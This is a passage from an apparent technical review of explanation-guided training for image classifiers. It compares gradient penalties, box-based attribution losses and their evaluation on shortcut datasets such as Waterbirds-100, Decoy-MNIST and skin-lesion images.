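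*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) instead penalises the largest gradient found when the marked pixels vary within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their original values. If the gradient for those pixels never exceeds $\delta$ in that region, changing them by $\varepsilon$ can't change the output by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. In the patch example, this penalty would detect the derivative of 1.5 at $t = 0.5$ if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5. Finding the true maximum is impractical for large networks, so the paper approximates it, for instance by trying random changes.

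Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group of test images the network classifies least accurately. For the skin images, the groups are benign with a patch, benign without one, and malignant. Worst-group accuracy was 52% with ordinary training, 63% with the plain gradient penalty and 78% with the version that tries random changes.

The plain penalty again flattened the network's response everywhere. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how far the gradient could vary when the marked pixels changed. On the patch, this range fell from 0.42 to 0.0017, but its ratio to the range on the rest of the image fell only from 0.93 to 0.84.

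### Training with boxes around objects

Researchers can also reward attribution inside the relevant region. In 2023, Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, subtracted mass accuracy (the energy-based pointing game) from the training loss. They counted only positive attribution and used boxes around the objects as masks. Shrinking every gradient doesn't lower this loss, because mass accuracy is a ratio. The loss also doesn't require attribution to fill the box, so background in the corners can have none.

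On everyday photographs, this loss produced the highest mass accuracy of the four compared, and a loss based on the distance between the map and the box produced the highest IoU. Each loss did best on the score it most resembles, so which kind of training appears to work depends largely on the score chosen. With boxes on only 25 training images, mass accuracy rose by up to 23 points while the F1 score for classification fell by 0.3. The network might have switched to equally good evidence on the object, or its maps might have changed more than its decisions.

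Waterbirds-100, a test with misleading backgrounds, gives clearer evidence. In its training set, waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds always on land. When Rao and colleagues supplied boxes for 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. The network's behaviour changed, but its accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained networks to classify the background instead, rewarding attribution outside the box. Worst-group accuracy then rose from 56.6% to 62.8%, which suggests that the method can direct networks to backgrounds as well as to birds.

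### Results from 2025 and 2026

Dembinsky and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether better maps mean better behaviour. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. Penalties on attribution raised mass accuracy by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies that showed only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in mass accuracy.

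They scored maps from six attribution methods. The penalties used gradient saliency, and the improvement carried over fairly well to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion (with a 12-by-12-pixel window), LIME and SHAP. Using only gradient-based methods in the evaluation would therefore have made the penalties look more successful.

The extra copies worked best for patches and backgrounds, which a mask can separate from the garment. They helped less with the tint, a shortcut that also covers the garment, so a mask can't mark it without marking the relevant region too.

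The score can also stop being an independent check when training uses no masks. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image was flipped or cropped. Grad-CAM's pointing game result rose from 27% to 36% and its mass accuracy from 11% to 18%. On three faithfulness tests, the new network did better than the old one on the first, worse on another and the same on the third. Earlier work showed that information outside the tumour can predict its type in this dataset, so a map that moves towards the tumour isn't necessarily more accurate.

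A model can also improve without any change in its overlap score. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, in *AIM* (2025), built networks that learn from the class labels alone which parts of an image to discard. On Waterbirds-100, one version raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 77.1%, while the overlap score, mass accuracy, stayed at 57.2%.

### Testing the retrained model

An overlap score is still a useful first check if it comes from a different kind of attribution method than the one used in training. If training penalized gradients, occlusion is a better choice than Integrated Gradients. The score should also be compared with a baseline, such as the same method's score on a network trained without the shortcut. Otherwise, LIME's 32% on Decoy-MNIST could look like evidence that the training failed.

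The next step is to alter the marked feature and measure the network's response. If $x_n'$ is image $n$ with only that feature changed, the average change in output is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|f(x_n) - f(x_n')\right|$$

Removing the patch that contributes $h(t)$ gives $D = 1$, although the gradient is zero. A network with a flattened response would have a small $D$ for any change, so researchers should also alter the relevant region and compare the two results.

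The test alteration should differ from anything in the training procedure. Dembinsky and colleagues tested their networks on garments against a plain average-coloured background, but the extra training copies had the same background. The networks' accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts is therefore better evidence.

Accuracy should be reported for every group, because a gain in one can come at the expense of another. Heo and colleagues' results on skin images show this:

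| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Gradient penalty and worst-case changes to the patch | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

With the gradient penalty, the network did better on benign images without a patch but missed many more cancers. Much of the apparent improvement could come from labeling more images benign. Adding worst-case changes to the patch during training recovered some of the lost performance.

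Even a real gain in accuracy may not depend on which features were marked. Friedrich and colleagues tested this on Decoy-MNIST by repeating the training with incorrect masks, which covered neither the square nor the digit. The gradient penalty improved accuracy by only 3.3 points with these masks, compared with 19.9 with the correct ones. But a penalty based on another attribution method, contextual decomposition, improved it by 17.8 points with the incorrect masks and 18.2 with the correct ones.
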